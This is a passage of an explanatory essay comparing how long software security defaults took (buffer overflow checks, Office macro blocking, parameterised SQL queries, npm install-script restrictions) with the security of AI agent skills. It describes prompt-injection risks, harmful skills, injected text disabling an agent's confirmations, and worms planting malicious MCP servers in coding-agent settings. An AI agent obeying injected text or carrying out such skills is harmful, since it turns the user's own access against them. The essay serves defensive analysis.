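The loop goes one step too far, since the array has no element `a[3]`. A C program compiled in the usual way doesn't check for this and writes to whatever comes next in memory. On Kendall's machine that was the variable `i`, so the loop reset its own counter to 0 and printed "0 1 2" repeatedly until somebody stopped it.

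This becomes a security flaw, called a buffer overflow, when the data comes from an attacker. In a message to the Bugtraq mailing list, Cowan (1997) quotes Steve Bellovin's recollection of an early version of Unix that stored the record of a user having logged in right next to the space for typed input. Input that was too long could overwrite that record.

An attacker can do more by changing a return address, the location where the processor continues after a function (a self-contained part of a program) finishes. Programs often store this address close to a function's arrays, so an overlong input can replace it with the address of instructions contained in the input itself. The processor then runs those instructions.

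### From ALGOL to C

A defence against this existed before the attack was widely known. *The Emperor's Old Clothes* (Hoare, 1980) describes the ALGOL compiler that the British company Elliott Brothers delivered in mid-1963. Each time a compiled program used an array, it checked that the position was inside the array. Years later, the company asked its customers whether they wanted an option to turn the checks off for speed. They unanimously refused, because they knew how often such errors occurred in everyday use. Hoare noted with "fear and horror" that in 1980 other language designers had still not learned this lesson.

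C came from a different family of languages, BCPL and B, which had no types and let programmers calculate memory addresses freely. Its designer, Dennis Ritchie, writes in *The Development of the C Language* that type safety "did not seem as important then" as it did later. He wanted programs fast enough to compete with hand-written machine instructions. In most expressions, C replaces an array with the address of its first element, and that address doesn't include the array's length. In the summer of 1973, Ritchie's group rewrote the core of Unix in C, and the two spread together.

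Because C doesn't store an array's length with the array, checks were hard to add later. Richard Jones and Paul Kelly explain in *Backwards-compatible bounds checking for arrays and pointers in C* that languages like ALGOL and Pascal can check arrays quickly enough for everyday use because they don't allow arithmetic on addresses. Kendall's tool for C had to store two limits with every address, and the programs it checked ran ten times slower. Kendall offered it for finding bugs rather than for use in finished products.

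### Known since 1972, stopped much later

James P. Anderson described the danger in a 1972 study, quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008). The operating system in the study copied data without properly checking the addresses, so a user could overwrite part of the system with new code and "seize control of the machine".

In November 1988, the Morris worm used the method against computers across the internet. Computer Archeology's *Morris Internet Worm* describes how the worm sent 536 bytes to a service that looked up information about users, overflowed the service's input array and replaced a return address. Programmers fixed that service, but other services had the same weakness. *Buffer Overflows*, by Cowan, Wagle and colleagues, reports that buffer overflows accounted for 9 of the 13 security advisories that the response centre CERT issued in 1998.

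In January 1998, Cowan, Pu and colleagues presented StackGuard, a change to the C compiler that protected programs without changes to their source code. It placed a random number, called a canary, beside each return address. An overflow normally has to overwrite the canary to reach the address, so the program checked the canary before each return and stopped if it had changed.

The developers tried existing attacks on eight programs, and StackGuard stopped all of them. Two attacks succeeded after small adjustments because they targeted data other than the return address. In timed tests, protected programs took 7% to 80% longer. Cowan and colleagues recommended StackGuard only for programs with full control of a machine, and using it meant recompiling each one.

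Operating systems later added two defences that didn't depend on the compiler in this way. With non-executable memory, the processor doesn't run instructions from areas meant for data. A programmer known as Solar Designer wrote a version for Linux before StackGuard appeared, but users had to install a modified system. With address randomisation, the system places parts of a program at unpredictable addresses, so the attacker doesn't know which address to write. Microsoft added non-executable memory to Windows XP in 2004 and address randomisation to Windows Vista in 2007, though at first neither covered every program.

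Shostack credits open discussion of the technique, especially a 1996 tutorial by Aleph One, with getting defences into compilers and operating systems. The timing supports this, since StackGuard followed soon after. But the worm had made the technique famous eight years before the tutorial, so publicity alone was not enough.

These defences make an overflow harder to exploit but don't prevent it. An attacker can sometimes redirect a program to instructions it already contains. *Prevention and Detection of Stack Buffer Overflow Attacks* (Kuperman, Brodley et al., 2005) still listed overflows among the most frequently reported remote attacks.

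### Rust and the figures from Android

Rust 1.0, released in 2015, brought checks back to the kind of software people usually write in C. Its compiler rejects many programs that could misuse memory, and the finished program checks array positions while it runs. Other languages already prevented overflows, but many pause the program to clean up memory. Such pauses are unacceptable in a phone's modem, for example, as Jacobs explains in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks*.

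Governments have mostly given advice. In 2022, the US National Security Agency urged organisations to use memory-safe languages where possible, according to BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade*. Google had announced support for Rust in Android a year earlier.

Android's memory flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022 (ThreatDown) and to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that it fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

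Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, estimates 0.2 memory flaws per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust estimate comes from a single flaw in about five million lines, which the team fixed before release, so the exact ratio is uncertain. People have also had more time to find flaws in the older code. The difference is still too large for these two factors to explain fully.

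Using a safer language did not slow Google's developers down. Changes written in Rust spent about 25% less time in review than those in C++, and the team had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. These figures measure development work, not how fast the software runs, but they weaken the argument that safety has too many drawbacks.

Old code remains the main obstacle. Modem software is still mostly C and C++, and Jacobs considers a complete rewrite unrealistic in the near term. For the Pixel 10, Google moved one exposed part, the code that reads replies from the internet's address directory, to Rust.

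For each attack, the table gives separate dates for when people knew of it, when a defence existed, and when users had that defence by default.

| Problem | Attack known | Defence exists | Defence on by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back door in a compiler | 1974; widely known from 1984 | Compiling twice: proposed 1998, demonstrated 2005 | Not in general use; Debian has required reproducible packages since 2026 |
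| Buffer overflow | 1972; widely known from 1988 | Array checks: 1963; StackGuard for C: 1998 | Elliott ALGOL: 1963; Windows: partly from 2004; Rust: 2015 |

Mainstream systems began protecting against buffer overflows by default in 2004, about 32 years after Anderson's study and 16 years after the Morris worm. Both figures understate the delay, because the 2004 protection was incomplete.

### Why a model can't be checked like a compiler

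Like source code, a skill has an effect only after a translator turns it into actions, and the user can't inspect that translator. But Thompson's attacker corrupts the translator and leaves the source code clean, while the author of a harmful skill writes the attack into the text and relies on an ordinary model to carry it out.

Compiling twice doesn't work for models because they meet neither of its requirements. A model may act differently each time it is given the same text. In McMillan's experiment, Claude Code applied the same written rule to some functions and not to others. So if two runs of a skill produce different actions, that isn't evidence of tampering.

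Developers could make a model more repeatable by removing the random choices from its output, but the meaning of a skill's prose would still not be fixed. Two C compilers should agree on what a program does because a language standard defines what most C statements mean. No standard does this for a skill's prose, so two models working as intended may reasonably act on it differently.

Exact comparison still works for the parts around the model. If a runtime's developers publish its source code, anyone can rebuild it. Anyone can also compare a skill's scripts and packages with approved copies. But a tester has to check the agent's actions against rules, as SkillDetonate does when it looks for private data leaving the machine.

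Array checks are a more useful precedent because they work without anyone knowing what a program is for. A sandbox similarly blocks access to a forbidden file regardless of the skill's text. But most of the runtimes that Zhong and colleagues compared don't turn on a sandbox by default, so many users go without a protection that already exists, as with C.

People give up protection for convenience as well as for speed. In October 1963, Hoare passed on a request from Elliott's customers to let programmers use variables without declaring them first. The committee in charge of ALGOL refused because declarations help a compiler catch mistakes. The designers of skills chose convenience when they gave up the typed operations of ChatGPT plugins.

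C also shows why such a choice is hard to reverse. The committee that wrote the 1989 C standard added a better way to declare functions, which let compilers check the values passed to them. It kept the old way legal because too many existing programs used it. A rule requiring skills to declare what they need would face the same difficulty, because so many existing skills lack such a declaration.

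## Scripting languages and document macros: how long protection took

People who compiled a C program knew it was a program, and most of them were programmers. Scripting languages changed this because an interpreter runs a script directly from its text. A program no longer needs its own binary file and can sit inside something that looks like data. Many scripting languages were also simple enough for office workers and hobbyists to write small programs and share them. Document macros and database commands built from text that website visitors typed both became security problems that lasted for decades.

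### Macros in Word documents

A macro is a series of commands that automates a task in an application, such as formatting a report. Muttik (1999) explains in *Throwback Thursday* that an application can record a user's keystrokes as a macro, so the user doesn't have to write any code. But Microsoft's macro languages were as powerful as ordinary programming languages. A macro could run as soon as somebody opened a document and could copy itself into other documents.

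Researchers knew early that macros could spread viruses. O'Reilly's *Macro Viruses* traces discussion of such viruses to the 1980s and mentions a 1989 security paper by Harold Highland. Macros in the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 could reach files only through the program's menus, so users would have seen an infection happening on their screens. In December 1994, Joel McNamara wrote two demonstration viruses, one for Word and one for Excel.

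Concept, the first macro virus to spread among the public, appeared in the summer of 1995 and soon became the most widespread virus yet. It did little damage, but The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* reported that people were worried because a document attached to an email could now carry a virus.

Melissa spread much faster. CERT (1999) received the first reports on the afternoon of Friday 26 March 1999. The virus arrived in a Word document attached to an email from a previous victim. The email claimed that the recipient had asked for the document. If the recipient opened it with macros enabled, Melissa mailed itself to the first 50 entries in every Outlook address book it could read. Some entries were mailing lists with many members. Melissa also infected the template that Word uses for new documents, so it could later send out a document the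 victim had written.

CERT found no new vulnerability in any of this. Word let macros use the victim's files and email program, and Melissa used them.

### Why warnings failed

Microsoft had already added a warning by then, first in Word 7.0a, which Muttik describes as a response to the viruses. Word 97, introduced in January 1997, displayed a warning that a document contained macros and that some macros might contain viruses. Users could disable the macros, enable them or leave the document closed, and the default was to disable them. Word 2000 had three security levels. At High, Word ignored macros unless they came from a source the user trusted. At Medium it prompted the user, and at Low it ran all macros.

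Word showed the same warning for useful and harmful macros because it couldn't determine what a macro was for. The warning could appear even for a file with no macros. Users who grew tired of it could switch it off permanently in Word 97. The Melissa virus lowered Word's security setting, so later macros ran without a warning.

Attackers also told users how to answer macro warnings. Days after Melissa, Microsoft (1999) described an Excel virus called Papa, which came with the message "Urgent info inside. Disregard macro warning." Since Office 2010, documents from the internet have opened in Protected View, which shows the text but doesn't run macros. Attackers responded by putting a notice at the top of the document that told readers to leave Protected View to see the contents.

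In March 2016, Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* reported that 98% of the threats aimed at Office used macros, and acknowledged that attackers were persuading users to enable them. The new feature blocked macros in files from the internet and gave users no button to override the block, but administrators had to turn the feature on. Ducklin, in *Office macro security*, points out that home users and small businesses could turn it on only if they knew how to edit Windows policies or the Windows settings database.

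### Blocked by default in 2022

Microsoft announced in February 2022 that it would make this block the default. Microsoft's Kellie Eickmeyer, quoted by Thurrott, said users could still enable macros by clicking a button and were doing so without knowing the consequences.

Windows attaches a label called the Mark of the Web to downloaded files and email attachments. Under the new default, Office does not run macros in files with this mark. Users can still remove the mark by ticking a box in the file's properties, but they can no longer enable the macros with a single click on a banner in the document.

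The change reached preview users on 12 April 2022. Organisations that shared documents through cloud services found that Office was blocking their own macros, and their complaints led Microsoft to withdraw the change by early July. Microsoft resumed the rollout on 20 July with clearer instructions. According to its *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, the block began to reach the main release channel on 27 July 2022 and the slowest channel on 10 January 2023. It applies only on Windows and exempts documents whose macros the user had enabled before the change.

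Protection became the default in the July 2022 release, 27 years and 7 months after McNamara's demonstration. Counting Word 97's warning as the protection would shorten the delay to about two years, but macros were still the main way to attack Office users almost two decades after that warning. Microsoft had a finished block in 2016 but did not turn it on for everyone until 2022, more than six years later.

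### What attackers did next

The email security company Proofpoint counts attackers' campaigns rather than infected computers. Its *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that macro use fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. According to Computer Weekly, campaigns using VBA, Office's main macro language, fell from just under 70 in October to just over 21 in June.

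Most users did not yet have the new default in June, so the block can't explain the whole fall. Attackers probably changed their methods in advance, since Microsoft had announced restrictions on an older kind of Excel macro in October 2021 and on VBA in February 2022. A single group's activity can also change these counts noticeably.

The later figures are more convincing. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) found that macros hardly appeared in campaigns in early 2023. IBM measured 93% less spam carrying documents with VBA macros in 2023 than in 2022.

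Attackers kept sending malware, but in other kinds of file. Between October 2021 and June 2022, the number of campaigns using archives, disk images and Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175%. The number using shortcut files rose by 1,675%, partly because such campaigns had been rare. An archive could also get a document past the block, because Windows marked the archive as coming from the internet but did not mark the document inside.

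None of these methods replaced macros. Proofpoint observed in May 2023 that attackers were still trying one technique after another and that none had proved reliable. The block therefore made attackers' work harder but did not stop them.

Microsoft's *MDDR 2025 Government Executive Summary* (2025) reports that by 2025 many attackers were using ClickFix, a technique that tricks people into running malicious code themselves. Microsoft does not link it to the macro block. The fake prerequisites in the ClawHavoc skills worked the same way as ClickFix.

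### Macros compared with skills and project settings

Macros, skills and project settings files can all save people work, and all can act with the rights of the person who uses them. The Melissa macro virus sent mail through the victim's Outlook, and a harmful skill can likewise use any files and accounts the agent can reach.

Word's prompt also resembles Claude Code's warning about skills. It warned about macros in general, as Claude Code's warning refers to code in general, and the user had to answer without knowing what the code would do. Papa came with advice to disregard the warning, and the FakeGit installation steps similarly included dismissing a Windows security warning.

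Melissa lowered Word's security level, much as injected text could switch off the agent's confirmations through a flaw in GitHub Copilot. Melissa also copied itself into the Word template, so it remained after the victim deleted the original document, just as a line that a skill adds to CLAUDE.md remains after the user deletes the skill.

Microsoft's remedy would suit project settings better than skills. Most Word documents contain no macros, so the block doesn't affect most people. Similarly, a repository is still useful if the runtime ignores its hooks and MCP servers, which is roughly how Restricted Mode works in Visual Studio Code. A runtime could ignore these settings in every repository from the internet until the user unblocked them in a separate step, away from the opening prompt. It would need a reliable record of where each file came from, and the archive trick shows that such a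 record can have gaps.

A skill is useless once its instructions and scripts are blocked, so nearly everyone who downloaded one would unblock it. Unblocking would become a habit, like clicking the old button to enable macros. It makes more sense to let skills run with limited access.

### SQL injection

Many websites keep their data in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. A simple login page might build its command by joining fixed text to whatever the visitor types:

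```
"SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name +
"' AND password = '" + password + "'"
```

If Anna types her name and the password "tulip", the database receives a sensible command. (A real site should compare a hash of the password, not the password itself.) The trouble starts with a visitor called O'Brien:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'O'Brien' AND password = 'tulip'
```

The database treats the apostrophe in O'Brien as the end of the name, tries to read `Brien` as part of the command, and reports an error. An attacker can choose the text after the apostrophe so that the command is valid but does something else. For example, the attacker could add a condition that is true for every user and log in without a password.

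The first public description of SQL injection appeared in the hacker magazine Phrack on 25 December 1998. *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998) showed how a visitor could add a second command to the one a site sent to its database. The article used Microsoft's database as its example. A colleague had reported the attack to Microsoft. According to rain.forest.puppy, Microsoft replied that it was not a problem.

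One kind of Microsoft web page already doubled every apostrophe, so that the database treated it as part of the text. This protected a search by name but not a search by telephone number, because numbers in SQL have no quotation marks around them and an attacker could add commands without using an apostrophe. Cleaning up input is fragile because the programmer has to know how the database will interpret each value.

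The same article recommended a better defence, which was to store the command in the database and pass the visitor's input to it as parameters. A parameterised query also keeps the two apart:

```
command: SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?
values:  O'Brien
         tulip
```

The database works out the structure of the command before the question marks are filled in, and then only compares the values with the stored names and passwords. The apostrophe in O'Brien therefore has no special meaning, and neither does anything an attacker types. But placeholders can stand only for values, so a programmer who lets visitors choose a table name still has to check it against a fixed list.

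### Why the unsafe way lasted

Joining pieces of text was easy, and it worked. A vulnerable login page and a safe one behave the same way when Anna logs in, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the difference. In the 2001 conference paper *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages*, Litchfield blamed the frequency of the flaw on developers who did not understand it or had never heard of it.

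Each site's developers had to fix this in their own code. Nobody could fix it centrally, as Microsoft later did with macros, because the finished command that reaches the database doesn't show which words a visitor typed.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, puts the peak of SQL injection attacks at around 2010, about 12 years after the Phrack article. A decade of break-ins then led to better defaults. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) notes that developers now rarely build an application entirely from scratch and often leave data storage to a framework, a ready-made base for an application. For developers who use such a framework as intended, the safe way to handle data is now also the easy way.

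SQL injection still ranks high among software weaknesses, although David C considers it rare in websites today. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it second, up from third the year before. OWASP (2025), a non-profit group that ranks the risks to web applications, puts injection of all kinds fifth, down from third in 2021, and rates SQL injection as infrequent but severe.

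These results are compatible because OWASP looks at how many tested applications have a weakness, while MITRE uses published vulnerability records. A flaw in an obscure product adds a record even if few sites use the product. SQL injection can therefore be uncommon among tested applications and still appear often in vulnerability records.

### Perl, PHP and web browsers

Perl has a taint mode that marks input from outside the program as tainted and blocks its use in risky operations, such as running a system command, until the programmer's code has checked it. Programmers usually have to turn this mode on themselves. SkillDetonate, the checker that runs skills in a sandbox, tracks sensitive data in a similar way.

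PHP, a language for websites, had a convenient setting called register_globals. It turned every value in a visitor's request into a variable in the program, so a visitor could set variables that the programmer expected only the program to set. PHP's developers switched the setting off by default in 2002 but did not remove it until 2012. Older programs depended on it, and until then their owners could turn it back on.

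In cross-site scripting, a site displays text from an attacker without marking it as text, and the visitor's browser runs the script inside it. MITRE ranks this weakness first. The main remedy is to convert special characters before displaying them, which many frameworks now do automatically. A site can also send a Content Security Policy, which lists the scripts the browser may run. Like a sandbox's list of approved addresses, it can stop a script that got past the first defence. Browsers apply the policy only if the site sends it, so this protection is still not a default.

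| Problem | Attack known | Defence exists | Defence on by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macros in documents | Demonstrated December 1994; widespread from 1995 | Warning: by January 1997; block for administrators: March 2016 | July 2022, on Windows |
| SQL injection | December 1998 | Parameters: recommended in the same article | No single date; frameworks spread it, mainly after 2010 |

### No parameterised query for a language model

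SQL injection and prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, both happen because a program mixes instructions with untrusted text. Parameterised queries can protect against SQL injection by enforcing the boundary that a database already has between commands and values. A language model has no such boundary, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks that nobody may ever fully prevent prompt injection, but finds that security specialists often assume it can be fixed in a similar way to SQL injection.

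By late 2026, researchers had made such attacks much less likely to succeed, but they had not found a way to make a model always keep instructions separate from data. Instruction hierarchies and spotlighting still rely on the model to select which instructions to follow in each case. An attacker who can reach many agents may still benefit from the 2.0% success rate that Anthropic reported for attacks on Claude Opus 5. By contrast, repeated attempts don't help against a correctly used parameterised query, because no wording can turn a value into a command.

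The nearest equivalents are the stricter defences outside the model that fix an agent's steps in advance. David C describes a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH as one of the first major publications on reducing prompt injection through system design. Text that arrives later can still fill in a value, such as a date or a price, and that value may be false, just as a visitor can enter a false name through a parameterised query. The agent also can't change its plan when it reads something unexpected.

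David C recommends treating a model as a "confused deputy", a program with extensive access that someone with less access can trick into acting for them. Designers should assume that an attacker may be able to directly use every tool the model can call, and should limit those tools with ordinary software. Filters for known phrases are a poor substitute because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

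David C also repeats a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email should therefore have no access to tools that the user wouldn't let the stranger use.

Applied to skills, the rule would give an agent only as much access as the user would give the skill's author. A skill that makes GIFs could work with one folder and no network connection. A skill that publishes software needs the user's publishing key, so the user has to decide whether to trust the skill's author with it.

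## Package managers: how long protection took

A package manager is a program that fetches software packages from a registry and installs them. Most packages depend on others, so a developer who asks for one may receive many more. Programmers have long had to decide whether to trust the people who wrote these packages, usually dozens of authors at once.

During installation, the package manager looks up each requested package by name, chooses a version that fits the developer's requirements, and does the same for every dependency. It then downloads and unpacks the files. Some package managers also run a script supplied by the package's author. Attackers have exploited each of these steps.

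### Signed archives

Linux distributions rely on mirrors, which are copies of the package archive run by universities, companies and volunteers. Whoever controls a mirror can try to swap a package for a malicious one. Debian has included the package manager APT since 1999, but APT didn't check for such swaps by default until Debian 4.0, released in April 2007. Debian signs an index that contains hashes of its package lists, and each list contains the hashes of the packages in it, so one signature protects the whole archive.

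The signature shows that Debian published a file, but not that the file is current. In *A Look in the Mirror* (2008), Cappos, Samuel and colleagues examined ten package managers and found all of them vulnerable to a malicious mirror. Such a mirror could keep offering an old, correctly signed package with a known flaw, or hide new updates. The researchers also invented a company and an administrator and applied to run mirrors for five popular distributions, all of which accepted.

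Samuel, Cappos and two colleagues described a remedy in 2010, The Update Framework, which divides signing among several keys. One key signs a short-lived statement of what is current, so a user's machine can detect when a mirror stops passing on updates. Other keys sign the packages, and a root key kept offline can replace any of the others. A thief who steals only the key for the short-lived statements can't approve a malicious package. In 2013, PyPI's maintainers received a proposal to adopt the framework, which they accepted in 2020.

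### Look-alike and internal names

Signing doesn't help a developer who asks for the wrong package. For a 2016 bachelor's thesis at the University of Hamburg, Nikolai Tschacher uploaded 214 packages to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for Ruby. Many had misspelt versions of popular names, and some had the names of modules that come with Python. During installation, each package ran a small program that reported to Tschacher and told the user about the mistake. Over several months, the program ran at 17,289 internet addresses, and it had administrator rights at 43.6% or more of them.

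Criminals used the same method, known as typosquatting. In August 2017, npm removed about 40 packages that stole developers' credentials, including crossenv, whose name imitated the popular cross-env. That December, npm began to reject new names that differed from existing ones only in punctuation. It couldn't reject every similar name, because many legitimate packages have similar names. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) describes a campaign from February 2026 that still used misspelt versions of real package names, such as claude-code.

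A developer who types a package's name correctly can still get the wrong package. Companies keep internal packages on private registries, and some package managers searched the private and public registries together and installed whichever package had the highest version number. In *Dependency Confusion* (2021), Alex Birsan described collecting the names of companies' internal packages, partly from code on their public websites, and uploading packages with those names and high version numbers to public registries. Birsan's code ran inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal, all of which allowed this kind of security testing.

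The remedy is to tie each package name to one source. By 2015, npm offered scoped names, where a prefix such as `@company/` belongs to one owner. The newer Python tool uv stops at the first registry that has the name, rather than comparing versions across registries. But companies with unscoped internal names or older tools still have to tie each name to a source themselves.

### Names and versions that change hands

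On 22 March 2016, a programmer in a dispute with npm over a name removed 273 packages from the registry. One of them, left-pad, was 11 lines long and added spaces or other characters to the start of text. Thousands of projects depended on it, often indirectly, and could no longer be built. Within minutes, someone else published a replacement under the same name. The replacement was harmless, but an attacker could have used the name to publish malicious code. npm restored the original that day and soon stopped letting authors remove packages more than 24 hours old without its help.

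Other registries went longer without blocking the reuse of removed packages' names. The security company JFrog reported in 2024 that anyone could re-register the names of about 22,000 packages removed from PyPI, and that an attacker had already taken over one of them.

Lockfiles with content hashes protect people who have installed a package before. npm began to create them by default in May 2017. A shortened entry looks like this:

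```
"node_modules/example-formatter": {
  "version": "1.4.2",
  "integrity": "sha512-..."
}
```

If the registry later delivers different content as version 1.4.2, the hash doesn't match and the installation stops. The first installation has no earlier hash to compare with, so the package manager accepts whatever the registry delivers.

Since September 2019, the tools for Go, a programming language from Google, have by default checked first installations of a package against a public database of hashes. Google can add entries to this database but can't alter old ones without detection, because every summary of the database depends on all earlier entries. A server therefore can't give a harmful version to one victim and a clean version to everyone else.

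The database does not check whether the code is safe, and permanent copies can help an attacker. In 2025, the security company Socket described a look-alike of the Go package BoltDB. The attacker had published a malicious version in 2021, waited for Google's mirror to store it, and then changed the version label on GitHub to point to clean code. Reviewers on GitHub saw the clean code, while Go's tools kept delivering the stored malicious copy.

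Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*, reports that PyPI now also freezes older releases, and blog.stephane-robert.info gives the limit as fourteen days. A PyPI release can contain several files, such as builds for different operating systems. Before this change, a thief with a publishing key could add a malicious file to a version that people had trusted for years.

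### Who may publish

A fixed version doesn't protect users if an attacker publishes the next one. In July 2018, an attacker published a malicious version of eslint-scope, a package for checking JavaScript, after getting into the account of a maintainer who had reused a password. npm had offered two-factor login since October 2017, but this maintainer had not turned it on. npm began requiring it for maintainers of its most-used packages during 2022, and PyPI has required it for all publishers since January 2024.

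Two-factor login would not have prevented the event-stream attack of 2018. The author of event-stream, a package with about two million downloads a week, no longer used it and handed it to a volunteer. The volunteer added a dependency, and a later version of that dependency contained code to steal from users of the Copay bitcoin wallet. The code was encrypted and could be decrypted only inside Copay, so other developers saw nothing unusual, and it went unnoticed for more than six weeks.

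Attackers also get past two-factor login by deceiving maintainers. In September 2025, a fake npm email led the maintainer of chalk and debug, two of the most popular packages, to enter a login code on the attacker's site.

Automated publishing created another weak point, because build servers had to store long-lived publishing keys that attackers could steal. PyPI introduced trusted publishing to replace these keys in April 2023, and npm did the same in July 2025. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and automated workflow may publish a package. When the workflow runs, the build service issues a signed statement identifying the workflow, and the registry exchanges this statement for a key that expires within minutes.

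Both registries also accept attestations, which are signed records of the repository and build that produced a package. npm introduced them in 2023 and PyPI in 2024. An attestation can expose a package that someone built from code on a private laptop instead of from the public source code, but it does not show that the source code is harmless.

Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes a gap in npm's version of trusted publishing. npm identified the approved repository by its name and did not check the permanent number that GitHub also supplies. If the maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, an attacker could register the old name, add a workflow with the right filename and publish the package. The security company Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages and tested the attack on a package of its own. The hijacked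 release had a valid attestation, which named the attacker's repository.

The same weakness left 121 skills open to takeover through abandoned GitHub names. GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom's report. A new trusted publishing set-up now expires after 48 hours unless somebody uses it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. In its statement, GitHub did not say whether it also tied older set-ups to their repositories.

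### The long argument over install scripts

npm has let packages run scripts during installation for most of its history. Some need this to compile code for the user's machine or to download a large program such as a test browser. But npm gave the same right to every package, including dependencies the developer had never heard of.

In March 2016, CERT warned that a malicious npm package could use its install script to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages, and so spread by itself. The warning was based on work by Sam Saccone. npm acknowledged the risk but considered install scripts useful enough to keep on by default. Developers could already turn them off with a setting.

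An install script runs immediately, often on a build server that holds valuable keys, and even if the application never uses the package. One argument for leaving the default alone was that blocking scripts gains little because the package's code will run anyway when the application uses it, which is true of many packages. But few packages need install scripts. Zahan and colleagues found in *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2022) that 2.2% of npm packages had them, compared with 93.9% of the known malicious packages they studied.

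npm's competitors were the first to restrict install scripts. pnpm began blocking dependencies' scripts by default in January 2025, and Bun also requires developers to approve each package that may run them. *npms defaults are bad* (2026) uses an attack on the popular package axios to argue that npm should do the same. The attacker published a clean package called plain-crypto-js and, 18 hours later, a version with a malicious install script. A hijacked release of axios then listed plain-crypto-js as a dependency, so installing that release was enough to infect a machine.

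Some dependencies could run code even when the developer had disabled scripts. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains that a dependency fetched from a Git repository could do this by including a settings file that replaced the Git program with another one. Claude Code had a similar problem when it ran Git before showing its trust prompt.

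npm finally changed its defaults in version 12, released on 8 July 2026, ten years and three months after CERT's warning. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm no longer runs dependencies' scripts or fetches dependencies from Git repositories and outside web addresses unless the developer allows it. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, notes that npm skips an unapproved script with a warning and completes the installation. A package that needed the script may then fail later, when the application tries to use it.

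Approval has the same weakness as the permission prompts of coding agents. Gooding points out that npm shows the command a script will run, but not which files it will read or which addresses it will contact. npm also stores the approvals in the project's package.json. That is convenient for a team, but a stranger's repository can already contain the stranger's approvals. npm still runs the project's own install scripts as before.

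Many developers don't have the new default yet because they get npm with Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Node.js 26.11.0, released on 7 October, still upgraded npm only to 11.20.0 (Realtime JSer.info, *Node.js 26.11.0 (Current)*, 2026). The first test version of Node.js 27, dated 29 October, includes npm 12.1.0 as a breaking change (Gonzaga, *Node.js 27.0.0-alpha.0.0.0 (Alpha)*, 2026).

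npm (2026) had asked the Node.js release team to bring the new defaults to versions 24 and 26, where most users are. Its request cites event-stream and the hijacked chalk and debug packages among the attacks that used install scripts or the choice of packages at installation. The new default would not have stopped either, because the harmful code ran later, in a finished application or a visitor's browser. The case for the change is much stronger for worms.

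### Shai-Hulud

Shai-Hulud, a worm of the kind CERT had warned about, reached npm in September 2025. It ran from an install script, searched the machine for passwords and keys, and published what it found in a public GitHub repository. If it found an npm publishing key, it released infected versions of the victim's other packages. GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages. In a second wave that November, the script ran before the rest of the installation, and stolen secrets appeared in more than 25,000 repositories.

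The 2026 variants also targeted coding agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* reports that SANDWORM_MODE, the campaign with the misspelt claude-code package, used at least 19 npm packages. It added malicious MCP servers to AI assistants' settings and collected API keys for nine language model providers. In June, a variant on PyPI infected MCP-themed packages and looked for coding assistants' keys, according to Help Net Security.

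The largest wave of the summer began on 4 August, when somebody took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a package for storing data. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026) counts over 440 infected packages with an estimated two billion downloads a month. The download figure reflects the packages' normal popularity, and the number of infected machines is unknown. Five days later, OX Security still found five repositories with infected settings files for Claude Code or Visual Studio Code. One of these repositories held the source code of a public MCP server.

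Every poisoned release in that wave had an install script of the kind that npm 12 had stopped running by default four weeks earlier. Older versions of npm still ran these scripts, and the new default had no effect on the hooks the worm planted in agents' settings.

Registries now often catch such releases quickly. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes a malicious release of a package for Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents in sandboxes. Researchers detected it on 8 October, about 11 minutes after publication. The sandboxes gave no protection because developers install the package on their own machines. The malicious code reportedly took configuration files for several AI development tools, along with npm and GitHub keys.

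Another worm, reported later that month, had stayed hidden for longer. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* reports that JFrog found it in 42 repositories belonging to 11 legitimate owners, with some activity dating back to July. The malicious files were over 12 megabytes each, too large for GitHub's code search to index. The worm could start through coding assistants or through a build file that older versions of npm process even when a package lists no install script.

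Waiting periods for new releases also became more common in 2026. pnpm has applied a 24-hour wait by default since April. GitHub says that in July its update service, Dependabot, began waiting three days before proposing a new version, except for security fixes. npm has offered a delay since February but leaves it off by default. Microsoft's package manager, NuGet, added a minimum-age setting for releases in November, according to Help Net Security's *NET 11 security changes target the software supply chain* (2026). TecAdmin's *November 2026 Tech Recap* (2026) lists a similar feature for Rust's Cargo.

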